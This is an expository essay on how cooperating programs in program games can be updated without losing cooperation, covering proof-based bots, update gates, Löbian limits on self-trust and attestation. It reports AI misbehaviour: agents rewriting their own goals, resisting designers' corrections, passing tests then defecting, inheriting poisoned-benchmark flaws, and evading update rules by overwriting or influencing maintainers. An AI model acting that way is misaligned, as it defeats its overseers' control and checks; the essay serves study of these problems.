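According to Critch and colleagues, Oesterheld argued in his original paper that mutual simulation takes less computation than mutual proof. They concede that the time FairBot's alphabetical search takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the argument for cooperation doesn't depend on the search order. If two FairBots check the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conclude that proof can be more efficient, because a well-chosen proof settles the whole loop at once, while a simulation has to work through it step by step.

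Filan similarly objected to Oesterheld that two ε-grounded FairBots call each other for longer as ε shrinks, while the proof stays the same length. Oesterheld agreed that this was basically right but thought a good compiler could avoid most of the waste. It could detect that two such programs were about to call each other repeatedly and that every possible chain of calls ends in cooperation, then return "cooperate" without making the calls. A compiler that does this is proving a narrow kind of theorem. Duclaux and colleagues likewise regard simulation and proof as closely related, since a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the program did.

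Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots with a smarter search could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer. They leave open how much the two programs' code could differ before the search became too slow, which matters more for updates than the best-case speed. A proof that Ann's program has ready may not apply to Bob's rewritten code, and finding a new one could take far longer. Running the new code doesn't require a proof. It also works for large neural networks, even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about them, as Cooper and colleagues note. But if each run of such a network takes 10 seconds, a chain of 99 runs takes 16.5 minutes.

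Ann can use both methods. Filan suggested trying a proof first and running the other program only if that fails. If her program finds a valid proof that Bob's will cooperate, running his would give the same answer, so the proof saves time without changing the result. Unlike with FairBot, Ann would still lose the small amount that ε-grounded FairBot gives up to defectors, but her program could cooperate with versions of Bob's that nobody knows how to prove anything about.

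## Can an agent answer for its own later versions?

Whether Ann's program compares texts, looks for proofs or runs the code, it has to check each new version of Bob's program. It could instead check once the rule that limits how Bob's program may change. If that rule allows only cooperative versions, Ann's program doesn't have to examine each one.

### A rule that covers every successor

Suppose Bob's program enforces this rule on its own updates:

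```
Install a successor only if it
    (a) has property P, and
    (b) enforces this same rule.
```

Let P be "cooperates with Ann's program". Ann checks that version 1 has P and enforces the rule. Version 1 can then install only a version 2 that has P and enforces the rule, version 2 can install only a version 3 that does the same, and so on. By induction, every later version cooperates with Ann's program.

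Without part (b), the argument stops after one step. Version 1 could install a version 2 that cooperates with Ann's program but has no update rule, and version 2 could then install a version 3 that defects. Neither step breaks a rule. Ann stopped checking after version 1, so she gets 0 and Bob gets 4. Requiring P of the next two or ten versions would only postpone the defection.

Part (b) uses the word "enforces" because a successor could contain the rule's text as a comment and ignore it. One solution is to put enforcement in a separate component that stays the same when the rest of the program is updated. Amin (2026) calls such a component a gate in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. A proposed change can come from any source, including a language model, but it must come with evidence, such as a proof that a small trusted program can check.

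Amin built an example around an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which in this case can also change it. One proposed change lets an expression start with a number instead of an operation and multiplies the numbers, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The gate accepts this change because a proof in Lean shows that it only extends the interpreter, so `(+ 1 2)` is still 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. A gate for Bob's program could accept only versions that treat every counterpart as the old version did, which would keep out hostile updates.

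### Rules that depend on each other

Bob would be unwise to accept the rule with P as it stands. If Ann later switched to a program that always defects, Bob's successors would have to keep cooperating with it, and he would get 0 every time. He wants his rule to bind his successors only while a similar rule binds Ann's, and Ann wants the same in reverse, so each commitment depends on the other.

Economists have studied circles of this kind. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, 2010) shows that players who can condition their commitments on each other's can sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, 2012) gives each contract a code number, as Gödel did with statements of arithmetic, so that two contracts can refer to each other without either containing the other's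 full text.

Neither paper is about software updates, but the idea applies to them too. Let P be "cooperates with a program if this same rule governs it, and otherwise defects". If Ann and Bob both adopt the rule, each program compares the other's rule with its own and ignores the rest of the code. This is CliqueBot applied to a few lines of text instead of a whole program. Bob can add comments, fix bugs or translate his program into another language, as long as his gate accepts the result. Only an edit to the rule would end cooperation, and the rule should need far fewer edits than the code.

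### Why a program can't vouch for its equal

In Amin's design, people decide which proof checker to trust. The problem is harder if Bob's program, and each version after it, has to approve its successor by its own reasoning. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a tile repeated across a floor.

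An agent can't work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent able to predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. So the agent has to rely on general facts about how the successor decides.

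Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, made this precise. Their agent has a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a valid proof, in some formal system T, that the result will be at least as good as the default. Suppose the agent is considering a successor built the same way, with a default that is at least as good as its own. It might reason as follows:

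1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If it takes the default, nothing is lost.
3. If it takes another action, T proves that this action is at least as good, so it is at least as good.

Step 3 assumes that whatever T proves is true. If the agent also reasons in T, it would have to prove this assumption within T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The agent therefore can't complete the argument, even if its successor is an exact copy.

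Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a milder case, in which a machine builds an assistant that proves theorems for it in the same formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved the statement the machine is waiting to act on. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but it still can't infer that the statement is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

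### The danger of too much trust

A formal system with an axiom that it is sound is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Soares show with an example that the problem also arises outside formal logic.

An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

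Software developers could run into the same problem. Suppose a bug in Bob's program makes Ann's program defect, and Bob's program is responsible for fixing it. If each version trusts the next to make sure the bug gets fixed, every version can put off the repair. Ann and Bob then each get 1 instead of 3 indefinitely.

An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory avoids the paradox. It can't prove that its successor is trustworthy, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the self-trust problem has to let an agent approve safe successors without bringing the paradox back.

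### Seven rewrites and then none

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is sound, T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this allows seven rewrites. The last version reasons in T₀ and can't approve another in the same way.

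Starting higher would allow more rewrites, but each step down also weakens the program, and this can cost it counterparts. Take the same ladder built on PA instead of set theory, and suppose Bob's program is the FairBot with the added check that PA is consistent. Ann's FairBot cooperates with it as long as her program searches for proofs one rung above PA. If her program then approves a successor that searches in plain PA, the successor finds no proof that Bob's program cooperates, so both programs defect, and each player's payoff falls from 3 to 1. (This case isn't in the literature, but it follows from the definitions.)

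Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented this kind of trust by adding the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" to HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. This required assuming a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms can't prove it exists. The assumption plays the same part as the higher rung of the ladder.

### Ladders that don't run out

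Fallenstein and Soares also describe a more hopeful result. There is an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which can prove that the next is right about a certain class of statements, so an agent can go on approving successors indefinitely.

The statements in question say that something holds at every time, and a computer can check each time separately. One example is "The AI does not destroy the world by time *t*", asserted for every *t*. "Bob's program cooperates with Ann's in every round" also qualifies, provided that a computer can work out what the program does in each round. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not qualify, because no single moment could show it to be false. A promise to eventually repair a bug has the same problem, but a promise to repair it by version 5 can be checked. Bob should therefore set deadlines for the promises he wants his successors to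 be able to pass on.

Weaver changes what an agent needs before it acts. He calls a statement *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In his system, anything true is assertible, but there is no axiom that anything assertible is true. Leaving out that axiom keeps the system consistent, provided that its arithmetical axioms are true. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also changes the agent's instructions so that if a statement would permit an action, the statement that it is assertible permits the action too. The agent can then act on its assistant's report without checking the proof.

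This works for an assistant that only proves theorems. A successor that acts by itself is harder to handle, because its predecessor has to approve all its future decisions at once. Weaver's solution gives each agent in the line a slightly different standard. The first may act if it is assertible that the goal will be achieved, with "it is assertible that" repeated κ₁ times. The number of repetitions drops by one with each successor, forever. A count starting from an ordinary whole number would eventually run out, so Weaver doesn't give the numbers definite values. He calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists for the problem as posed. He also assumes, without proof, that his earlier results still hold in the enlarged system. A counterpart who wants to know whether Bob's tenth version will cooperate gets an answer that is hard to interpret.

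A more recent proposal, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), traces the problem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents. These logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about itself. The paper offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, so it may not limit an agent that weighs probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and try to build positive results on it. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

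Demski and colleagues study two kinds of agent that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends doing whatever one would have wanted to commit to in advance. The first kind chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. They prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, but find this unsatisfying because the agent has no later decisions left to trust. The second kind decides each response when the situation arises, which is more realistic. It too never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the proof assumes that its separate decisions never interfere with one another, an assumption Demski and colleagues call bold and unjustifiable.

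Both proofs also assume a fair world, where an agent's payoff depends on what it does and not on how it is written. Demski and colleagues give the example of punishing an agent for being written in C++ instead of Python as a case of unfairness. CliqueBot also punishes agents for how they are written. An agent surrounded by CliqueBots has a good reason to modify itself, because it can raise its payoff from 1 to 3 by replacing its code with theirs. The theorems therefore don't apply when an agent meets others that respond to the wording of its code.

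Using probabilities does not remove the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities to get around the self-trust problem, is subject to the paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

### What FairBot can do without self-trust

Two FairBots cooperate without either having to trust PA. Applying Löb's theorem requires only that each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does, and the programs' code guarantees this whether or not PA's theorems are true. The same theorem prevents an agent from vouching for an equally strong successor, because the agent would need to know that a whole range of future proofs will be correct, which no program's code guarantees.

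This makes some promises about successors much easier to keep than others. Suppose Bob's update rule uses this property:

P = "if PA proves that the counterpart cooperates with this program, then this program cooperates"

Bob's gate can require a PA proof that the new code has P. By the same five-line argument as before, every version that passes will cooperate with Ann's FairBot. The gate does not rely on PA being sound. So Bob can give Ann a guarantee that covers all his successors.

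Bob can't get an equally good guarantee for himself, because a program that always cooperates also has P and would earn him 0 against every defector. He could also require that successors never cooperate with a defector, but his program would then have to prove that a FairBot meets this requirement. PA can't prove this even when the defector is unconditional, which is why PrudentBot needs PA+1. Bob's program would need a stronger system than its successor uses, so each version would again need a stronger system than the next.

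Testing a successor has a different purpose from testing a stranger, even though in both cases a program has to rely on another program whose actions it can't fully predict. For example, FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, which is a good counterpart but would be a bad successor because it would cooperate even with programs that defect against it.

### When an old version meets a new one

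Old and new versions of Ann's program may run side by side for months, and they may meet. The newer version's author had the older version's code and could design the new version around it, but the older version's author could not do the reverse. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a similar imbalance between an agent and the smarter successor it builds. The agent has full control over what the successor will be, but the successor can then outthink it.

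Whether the newer version will take advantage depends on its goals. Suppose both versions want Ann to do well, and she receives both payoffs. She gets a total of 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. The versions then no longer face a dilemma, and the newer one should cooperate even with an old CliqueBot that defects against it, since this gives Ann 4 instead of 2.

Now suppose the newer version values the older one's payoff less than its own, giving it a weight *w* between 0 and 1. By cooperating, the newer version gives up 1 point and the older one gains 3, so cooperation is worthwhile for the newer version only if 3*w* is more than 1. If *w* is less than a third, the newer version will defect whenever it can. If Ann wrote the older version to cooperate with every successor, each encounter then gives the newer version 4 points and the older one 0. Ann's total falls from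 6 to 4, and the loss grows with the number of older copies in service.

Two versions of an agent can share all their goals and still stay with an inferior old protocol because each expects the other to use it. Demski and colleagues describe a similar problem for an agent that has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the other press will be green with probability *p*, green is worth 10*p* dollars on average and red 5(1 − *p*), so it presses red whenever *p* is below a third.

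### Will the newer version keep the old goals?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will normally protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions pursue them too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is so. They compared three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves at any time:

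- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. It does best by adopting a goal that everything satisfies. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it change its own goal, and it gives itself full marks for any position.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goals but overlooks the effect of a rewrite on its later actions. It is indifferent between good and bad rewrites, so it may damage itself by accident.
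- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present goals and takes the effect of a rewrite into account. Everitt and colleagues prove that all its later versions act as well as possible by the original goals.

The last result doesn't cover Ann's old copies, because its proof assumes that the agent's rewrites affect what it later observes only through its actions. Everitt and colleagues consider this reasonable if the agent's internals are protected from outside interference. In a program game, however, the other players read those internals and respond to them. A realistic agent might then change its goals on purpose, because other players would cooperate with an agent that had the new goals but not with one that had the old ones. The change would serve its original goals in those encounters, but the theorem doesn't establish how the changed agent would treat an older copy.

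The proof also assumes perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, allowed the agent to make small mistakes. Each choice may fall short of the best one by up to ε in expected value, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step. After *t* steps, self-modification may have cost the agent as much as

ε/γ^(*t*−1)

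up to the most it could have earned, which is 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that maximum is 10. The possible loss is about 0.07 after 20 steps, 0.6 after 40 and 5 after 60, and by step 67 it covers everything. The growth comes from discounting. A rewrite that will do great harm in 60 steps looks like a tiny mistake today, so it falls within the agent's margin of error.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous. If the agent always chooses perfectly but its goals are off by 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 in this example, however long it runs. Such an agent has no reason to make its goals worse. These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do this badly, but they worry about the long run even if the decline is much slower. Their model doesn't include humans who might notice the drift and correct it. Still, the old version can't rule out the worst case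 by assuming that its successor is nearly rational.

The old version is safer relying on the update rule. If the rule requires every successor to cooperate with earlier versions, and the old version can verify that the gate admitted the newcomer, the newcomer's goals no longer matter. The old version needs evidence of descent, such as a signature made with a key that only the gate holds, because anyone could copy the rule's text into a defector.

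### Ways around the rule

The economists' theorems assume that a commitment binds once a player has made it. Bob's update rule binds only if there is no other way to change his program. If he can log in as administrator and overwrite the file, the rule does not protect Ann.

Closing every such route is difficult. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a robot plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and even when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. Tětek and colleagues add that a system might influence the people who maintain it or exploit its own bugs. Bob can also avoid modification entirely by leaving the old program and its rule intact, writing a new program that isn't officially a successor, and sending that one to meet Ann's. To prevent this, either the rule has to cover every program that plays for Bob, or Ann's program has to reject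 any that the rule doesn't cover.

### Properties that are too vague or too strict

A rule can also preserve a property that doesn't guarantee cooperation. If P is "cooperates in our 1,000 test encounters", a version that recognises the tests can pass them and then defect against Ann. Its successors can do the same, and part (b) doesn't prevent this.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows how a flaw can pass from one version of a system to the next. The system, Hyperagents, has one component that performs tasks and another that rewrites both components. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks involving self-signed certificates, which no independent party has vouched for, in the benchmark used to evaluate new versions. The system then added a standing instruction to skip certificate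 checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The system had no rule that made security a condition for accepting a new version, so nothing removed the flaw. Pu and colleagues also warn that when a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the criteria have changed. Part (b) of Bob's rule is meant to prevent this.

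A precise property has the opposite drawback, because it preserves mistakes along with cooperation. Suppose P requires Bob's successors to cooperate with a particular program, and someone later discovers that this program defects against them. Bob gets 0 in every such encounter, and his gate will reject any update that would fix this. Everitt and colleagues note that goals have the same problem, and that a realistic agent given the wrong ones will resist its designers' attempts to change them.

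Amin's design allows repairs because a gate's policy can change, but only through another gate one level up. Ann then has to examine the upper gate too, because a lax one would let Bob weaken P and install a defector. However many levels there are, she has to reach one that Bob can't change or that she trusts for some other reason.

Ann and Bob could instead agree that either may change their rule only with the other's consent. Bob then can't secretly weaken P, and they can still correct a mistake that hurts them both. But if a mistake gives Ann 4 and Bob 0, she has no reason to consent to correcting it.

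## How can two programs change versions without a break in cooperation?

Even when Ann and Bob both want a change, one of them will usually install it before the other. Whether cooperation survives the time in between depends mostly on what the old versions accept.

### Two CliqueBots move to version 2

Suppose Ann and Bob both run version 1 of CliqueBot and have agreed to move to version 2. Like version 1, version 2 cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Their programs meet once a day. If Ann installs version 2 on Monday morning and Bob installs it on Thursday morning, the programs defect against each other on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each player gets 3 points over those days instead of 9. Until Bob updates, Ann can restore cooperation on her own only by going back to version 1.

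A bridge version might seem to help. It would accept version 1, version 2 and its own copies, so that Ann could run it until Bob was ready. The table shows every pairing, with Ann's payoff first:

| | Bob: version 1 | Bob: bridge | Bob: version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: version 1** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: bridge** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann: version 2** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

The bridge makes things worse. It cooperates with Bob's version 1, which defects against it, so Ann gets 0 instead of the 1 she would have gotten by going straight to version 2. She could have the bridge accept only programs that accept it in return, but neither version 1 nor version 2 does, so the bridge would be another CliqueBot, cooperating only with its own copies.

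If Ann and Bob move from the top left of the table to the bottom right by changing one program at a time, they lose mutual cooperation at the first change, whoever goes first. To avoid this, they have to switch at the same moment, or version 1 must have been tolerant from the start.

The two programs can easily switch together if one computer receives both files, as in Tennenholtz's setting. That computer can hold Ann's new version until Bob's arrives, then replace both between two encounters. If the programs run on separate machines, the clocks must be synchronized. If the programs meet every second and Ann's clock is a minute fast, each player loses 120 points over the 60 mismatched encounters.

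### Accept, switch, drop

Now suppose version 1 was built to be tolerant, using lists of approved hashes and the two-part test. Two programs then cooperate only if each one's list contains the hash of the other's code. Ann and Bob can change versions in three steps:

1. **Accept:** both add the hash of version 2 to their lists.
2. **Switch:** both replace the code of version 1 with that of version 2.
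3. **Drop:** both delete the hash of version 1.

The next table shows what the programs do when the players have got to different points:

| | Bob: not started | Bob: accepted | Bob: switched | Bob: dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: not started** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **Ann: accepted** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Ann: switched** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
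| **Ann: dropped** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Cooperation continues as long as neither player gets more than one step ahead. Within a step, they can go in either order and take as long as they like. Ann can check Bob's progress by reading his code and list, so she doesn't have to take his word for it.

Programs that look for proofs must be updated in the same order. Ann has to move her PrudentBot's DefectBot test up to PA+2 before Bob moves his FairBot to PA+1, or the two programs will defect against each other until she does.

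The two-part test also limits the damage if someone gets the order wrong, since both programs then defect and each player gets 1. With a one-part test, which checks only whether the other's code is on one's own list, a player can profit from bad timing. If Ann switches before Bob has added version 2 to his list, her program accepts his while his rejects hers. She gets 0 and he gets 4, so he gains by delaying. He also gains if he deletes version 1's hash while Ann still runs it, because she again gets 0 and he gets 4.

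Even under the two-part test, Bob can gain by delaying an update that repairs a security flaw. Suppose he has found a way to make version 1 defect while its code still matches the approved hash. Ann's program accepts version 1 until she drops it, so Bob can stay on it and collect 4 in every encounter. He has no reason to switch while she accepts it, so she needs to set a date for dropping version 1 whether or not he has switched. If Bob was merely slow to update, each of them loses 2 points per encounter from that date until he switches.

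With more players, everyone has to accept version 2 before anyone switches to avoid a break in cooperation. If one of Ann's twenty counterparts hasn't accepted it, she can still switch, but she and that counterpart will defect against each other until it does.

### An update that stays dormant until both sides have it

Ann could instead install an update that does nothing until Bob has it too. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied programs of this kind in the context of bargaining, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, the meeting doesn't happen and both employers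 get 0.

The remedy is to wrap each program in a renegotiation routine. The original program becomes the default, and the wrapper adds a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players:

```
RenegotiationProgram(other program):
    if other program is also a renegotiation program:
        outcome = what our two defaults do against each other
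        if both renegotiation functions give the same replacement:
            return my action in the replacement
        else:
            return my action in outcome
    else:
        return what my default does against other program
```

If both assistants switch to slot 3 when they fail to agree, each employer gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that when both players wrap their programs with the same renegotiation function, neither ends up worse off than with the defaults alone, whatever the defaults are.

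Renegotiation can restore cooperation between different versions of CliqueBot. Suppose Ann's default is version 1 and Bob's is version 2, and both renegotiation functions replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation. The defaults would defect against each other, so the wrapped programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. From then on, either player can update the CliqueBot inside the wrapper without asking the other. However, the wrapper can't undo exploitation. If a careless update makes Ann's default cooperate while Bob's defects, she still gets 0, because no other outcome is at least as good for both players.

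The guarantee compares two wrapped programs with two unwrapped ones, so it doesn't establish whether Ann should wrap hers first. A further result shows that if she is certain Bob won't punish renegotiation, she expects to do at least as well with the wrapper as without it, even if her other beliefs about his program are wrong. Not punishing renegotiation means that any program Bob might submit either renegotiates successfully with Ann's or treats her wrapped program exactly as it would treat her default.

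CliqueBot violates this assumption. Suppose Ann wraps her version 1 and Bob leaves his unchanged. His program finds extra text in hers and defects. Her program detects that his doesn't renegotiate and falls back on version 1, which identifies his as an exact copy of itself and cooperates. She gets 0 and he gets 4. She can avoid getting 0 by making "my own text" in the default refer to the whole wrapped program, but then both programs defect.

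ε-grounded FairBot causes no such trouble. It runs Ann's wrapped program and gets the answer that her default would have given. FairBot normally also keeps cooperating if Ann's default is a FairBot, because it is easy to prove that the wrapper falls back on its default. So a dormant update, like the three-step sequence, requires an old version that tolerates some change. Its advantage is that Ann and Bob can install it months apart, in either order, without agreeing on dates.

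Renegotiation functions can also change between versions. If Bob's next release proposes a different replacement from Ann's, both programs fall back on their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable replacements, and this set may depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. An old and a new release can then still cooperate if both sets include mutual cooperation and the rule picks it. The players must agree on the rule beforehand, which DiGiovanni and colleagues compare to agreeing on a programming language.

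Under similar assumptions about punishment, they prove that each player will want a program that guarantees at least that player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the scheduling example, this floor is 1 for each player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the floor is useless because it is 0, and Ann can do better than that by always defecting. A lone defection is efficient because any change would leave the defector with less than 4, and it gives the cooperator 0.

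### Notice and small stakes

Before Ann switches to version 2, Bob has to review it and add it to his list. She can give him time by publishing the code before she runs it. If his review takes ten days and updating his machines takes two, twelve days' notice is enough. With only five days' notice, the programs would defect against each other for a week. Ann doesn't need to give notice if Bob's program can finish its own check during the encounter, as ε-grounded FairBot does.

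Advance notice matters most if Bob accepts new versions unless he objects, as with a version range. Without notice, he would have no chance to block a hostile update, which would give Ann a payoff of 4 the first time it ran.

If Ann announces a hostile update, Bob's program can still cooperate with version 1 until she replaces it. In an ordinary repeated game with a known last round, self-interested players defect in that round because defecting can no longer lose them future cooperation. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Programs that read each other's code avoid this because their cooperation depends on the code in the current encounter.

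Bob could also try out version 2 when little is at stake. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses long-term partners who choose the stakes together, when neither knows whether the other will cooperate or betray them. In the best equilibria, the stakes usually start small and grow, and players who intend to betray their partner reveal themselves early. Trustworthy partners can then cooperate, however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

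Playing at small stakes after an update is a better way to catch bugs than malice. If version 2 of Ann's program defects because of a bug and Bob's program meets it at a tenth of the usual stakes, he loses 0.3 points of expected payoff instead of 3. A hostile version could cooperate until the stakes are high and then defect. Bob can prevent that if he can hide the stakes from Ann's program or find the plan in her code.

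### Is the code that was read the code that runs?

All these arrangements fail if Ann can show Bob one program and run another. She could then deviate without detection, and Duclaux and colleagues proved that undetectable deviations rule out cooperation in any pure equilibrium.

Remote attestation, a technique from computer security, partly solves this problem. A verifier sends a challenge to another machine, where a protected component replies with a cryptographic summary of the software in that machine's memory. The reply is hard to forge, but as *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains, it describes the code only at the moment the machine computes it. Suppose Bob checks Ann's machine at 9:00 and again at noon. Both checks would succeed even if she installed a defector at 10:00, played against him at 10:30 and restored the approved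 code at 11:00.

A technique called RATA closes this gap by recording when the program memory last changed. In one of its two designs, the machine records the time from a secure clock whenever it detects a change. The other design, for machines without such a clock, ties changes to the times of the verifier's challenges. In the example, the noon check would show a change at 11:00, when Bob knows of no authorised update. The record also makes checking faster, because the machine usually doesn't have to summarise its entire memory. On a small processor with 8 kilobytes of program memory, a check takes about 50 milliseconds instead of a second.

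*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) proves that this works. TOCTOU refers to the gap between the "time of check" and the "time of use". To hide her change, Ann would have to report a false time. But the true time is stored in the memory that the summary covers, so the false report wouldn't match the summary unless she could forge the summary too. The proof assumes that the hardware always records the latest change and that she can't overwrite the record.

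The noon check exposes the defector an hour and a half after Bob has lost 3 points to it. A third party could prevent this loss by holding back both actions until a second check shows that neither program has changed since the other read it. The record must also cover everything that affects the decision. If Ann keeps her list of approved hashes outside the monitored memory, she can empty it and the record won't show the change.

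When Bob can't inspect Ann's machine, he can ask her to promise how she will act instead of what code she will run. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify by watching the game and that courts or the players' reputations can enforce. Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, so a fine of more than 1 point would deter Ann if she were sure to be fined. If only half of violations lead to a fine, the fine has to be more than 2 points. She can then update her code as often as she likes, but Bob still gets 0 if she breaks the promise, unless he receives the fine.

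### Changing plans until a deadline

Every encounter has counted so far, but sometimes players can revise their choices for a while before anything counts, as when two companies adjust their programs before a joint launch. Economists call this a revision game. Kamada and Kandori showed in *Revision Games* (2020) that players can sometimes cooperate in these games even though they interact only once and don't read each other's code.

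Both players prepare an action at the start, and each can see what the other has prepared. Chances to revise come at random until a deadline, when the actions last prepared take effect. The players cooperate because if one prepares to take advantage of the other, both will switch to the uncooperative action at the next chance. This threat weakens towards the deadline because another chance to revise becomes less likely.

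In *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications*, Kamada and Kandori (2019) analyze a game where each player chooses how much to give the other. When a player gives an amount *a*, the recipient gains *a* and the giver loses *ca*², where *c* is a constant. If chances to revise come once a day on average, the best plan is to prepare the ideal amount until one day before the deadline, then reduce it steadily to zero. On average, this earns the players 2/e, or about 74%, of what they would get from full cooperation. In *Revision Games Part I*, Kamada and Kandori (2018) find that the corresponding share is 97% in a model of two firms choosing how much to produce.

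A small mistake need not end the cooperation. In the original strategy, both players stop cooperating until the deadline after a single deviation. In *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021) limit the punishment to a fixed share of the remaining time. If that share is 30% and Bob uploads the wrong file ten days before the deadline, both players prepare to defect for three days and then return to the plan.

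With the standard payoffs, however, the threat doesn't work at all. Suppose both players have prepared to cooperate and Bob gets a chance to revise, with probability *p* that another will follow. If he prepares to defect, he gains 1 if no other chance comes, but loses 2 if one does, because both players then end up defecting. Defecting is therefore better for him whenever *p* is below a third, which is bound to happen near the deadline. Since both players will defect in that last stretch anyway, the prospect of a revision there deters nobody from defecting earlier. The same reasoning then rules out cooperation in the stretch before it, and so on back to the start.

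Kamada and Kandori's theorem still rules out cooperation when players can cooperate by degrees, if each unit given lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Cooperation was possible in the giving example because giving the first small amount barely lowered the giver's payoff.

A random deadline can restore cooperation. In Kamada and Kandori's illustration, two samurai choose each day whether to prepare to defend a village or hide, and bandits attack once, on an unpredictable night. There is always a good chance of another day, so the threat of retaliation remains. With the standard payoffs and patient players, cooperation is possible if the chance that a day passes without the attack is at least a third.

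Programs that read each other can sustain cooperation despite a fixed deadline. If Ann and Bob prepare CliqueBots instead of actions, Bob can replace his with a defector at the last second, but Ann's CliqueBot will read the defector and defect. This works only if both players stop changing their code before the programs read each other. Critch and colleagues suggest that research on such programs might reveal new strategies for revision games.

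Research on revision games also addresses which version the players end up with. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) let each player revise at separate random times in *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*. Suppose the players can choose only version 1 or version 2. Each gets 3 if both use version 1, 3.2 if both use version 2, and 1 if their versions differ. Calcagno and colleagues prove that with enough time before the deadline, both players will almost certainly end up with version 2. Ann can safely prepare it first, because Bob will follow at his next chance and neither will then want to switch. The result would not apply if either player could also choose the lenient bridge version, because the other could then get 4.

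If Ann prefers version 1 and Bob prefers version 2 by the same margin, they end up on the version preferred by the player who revises less often. Suppose Ann can revise about once a month and Bob about once a week. If Ann is on version 1 and Bob is on version 2 as the deadline approaches, Ann may not get another chance to change hers, so Bob has to switch to version 1.

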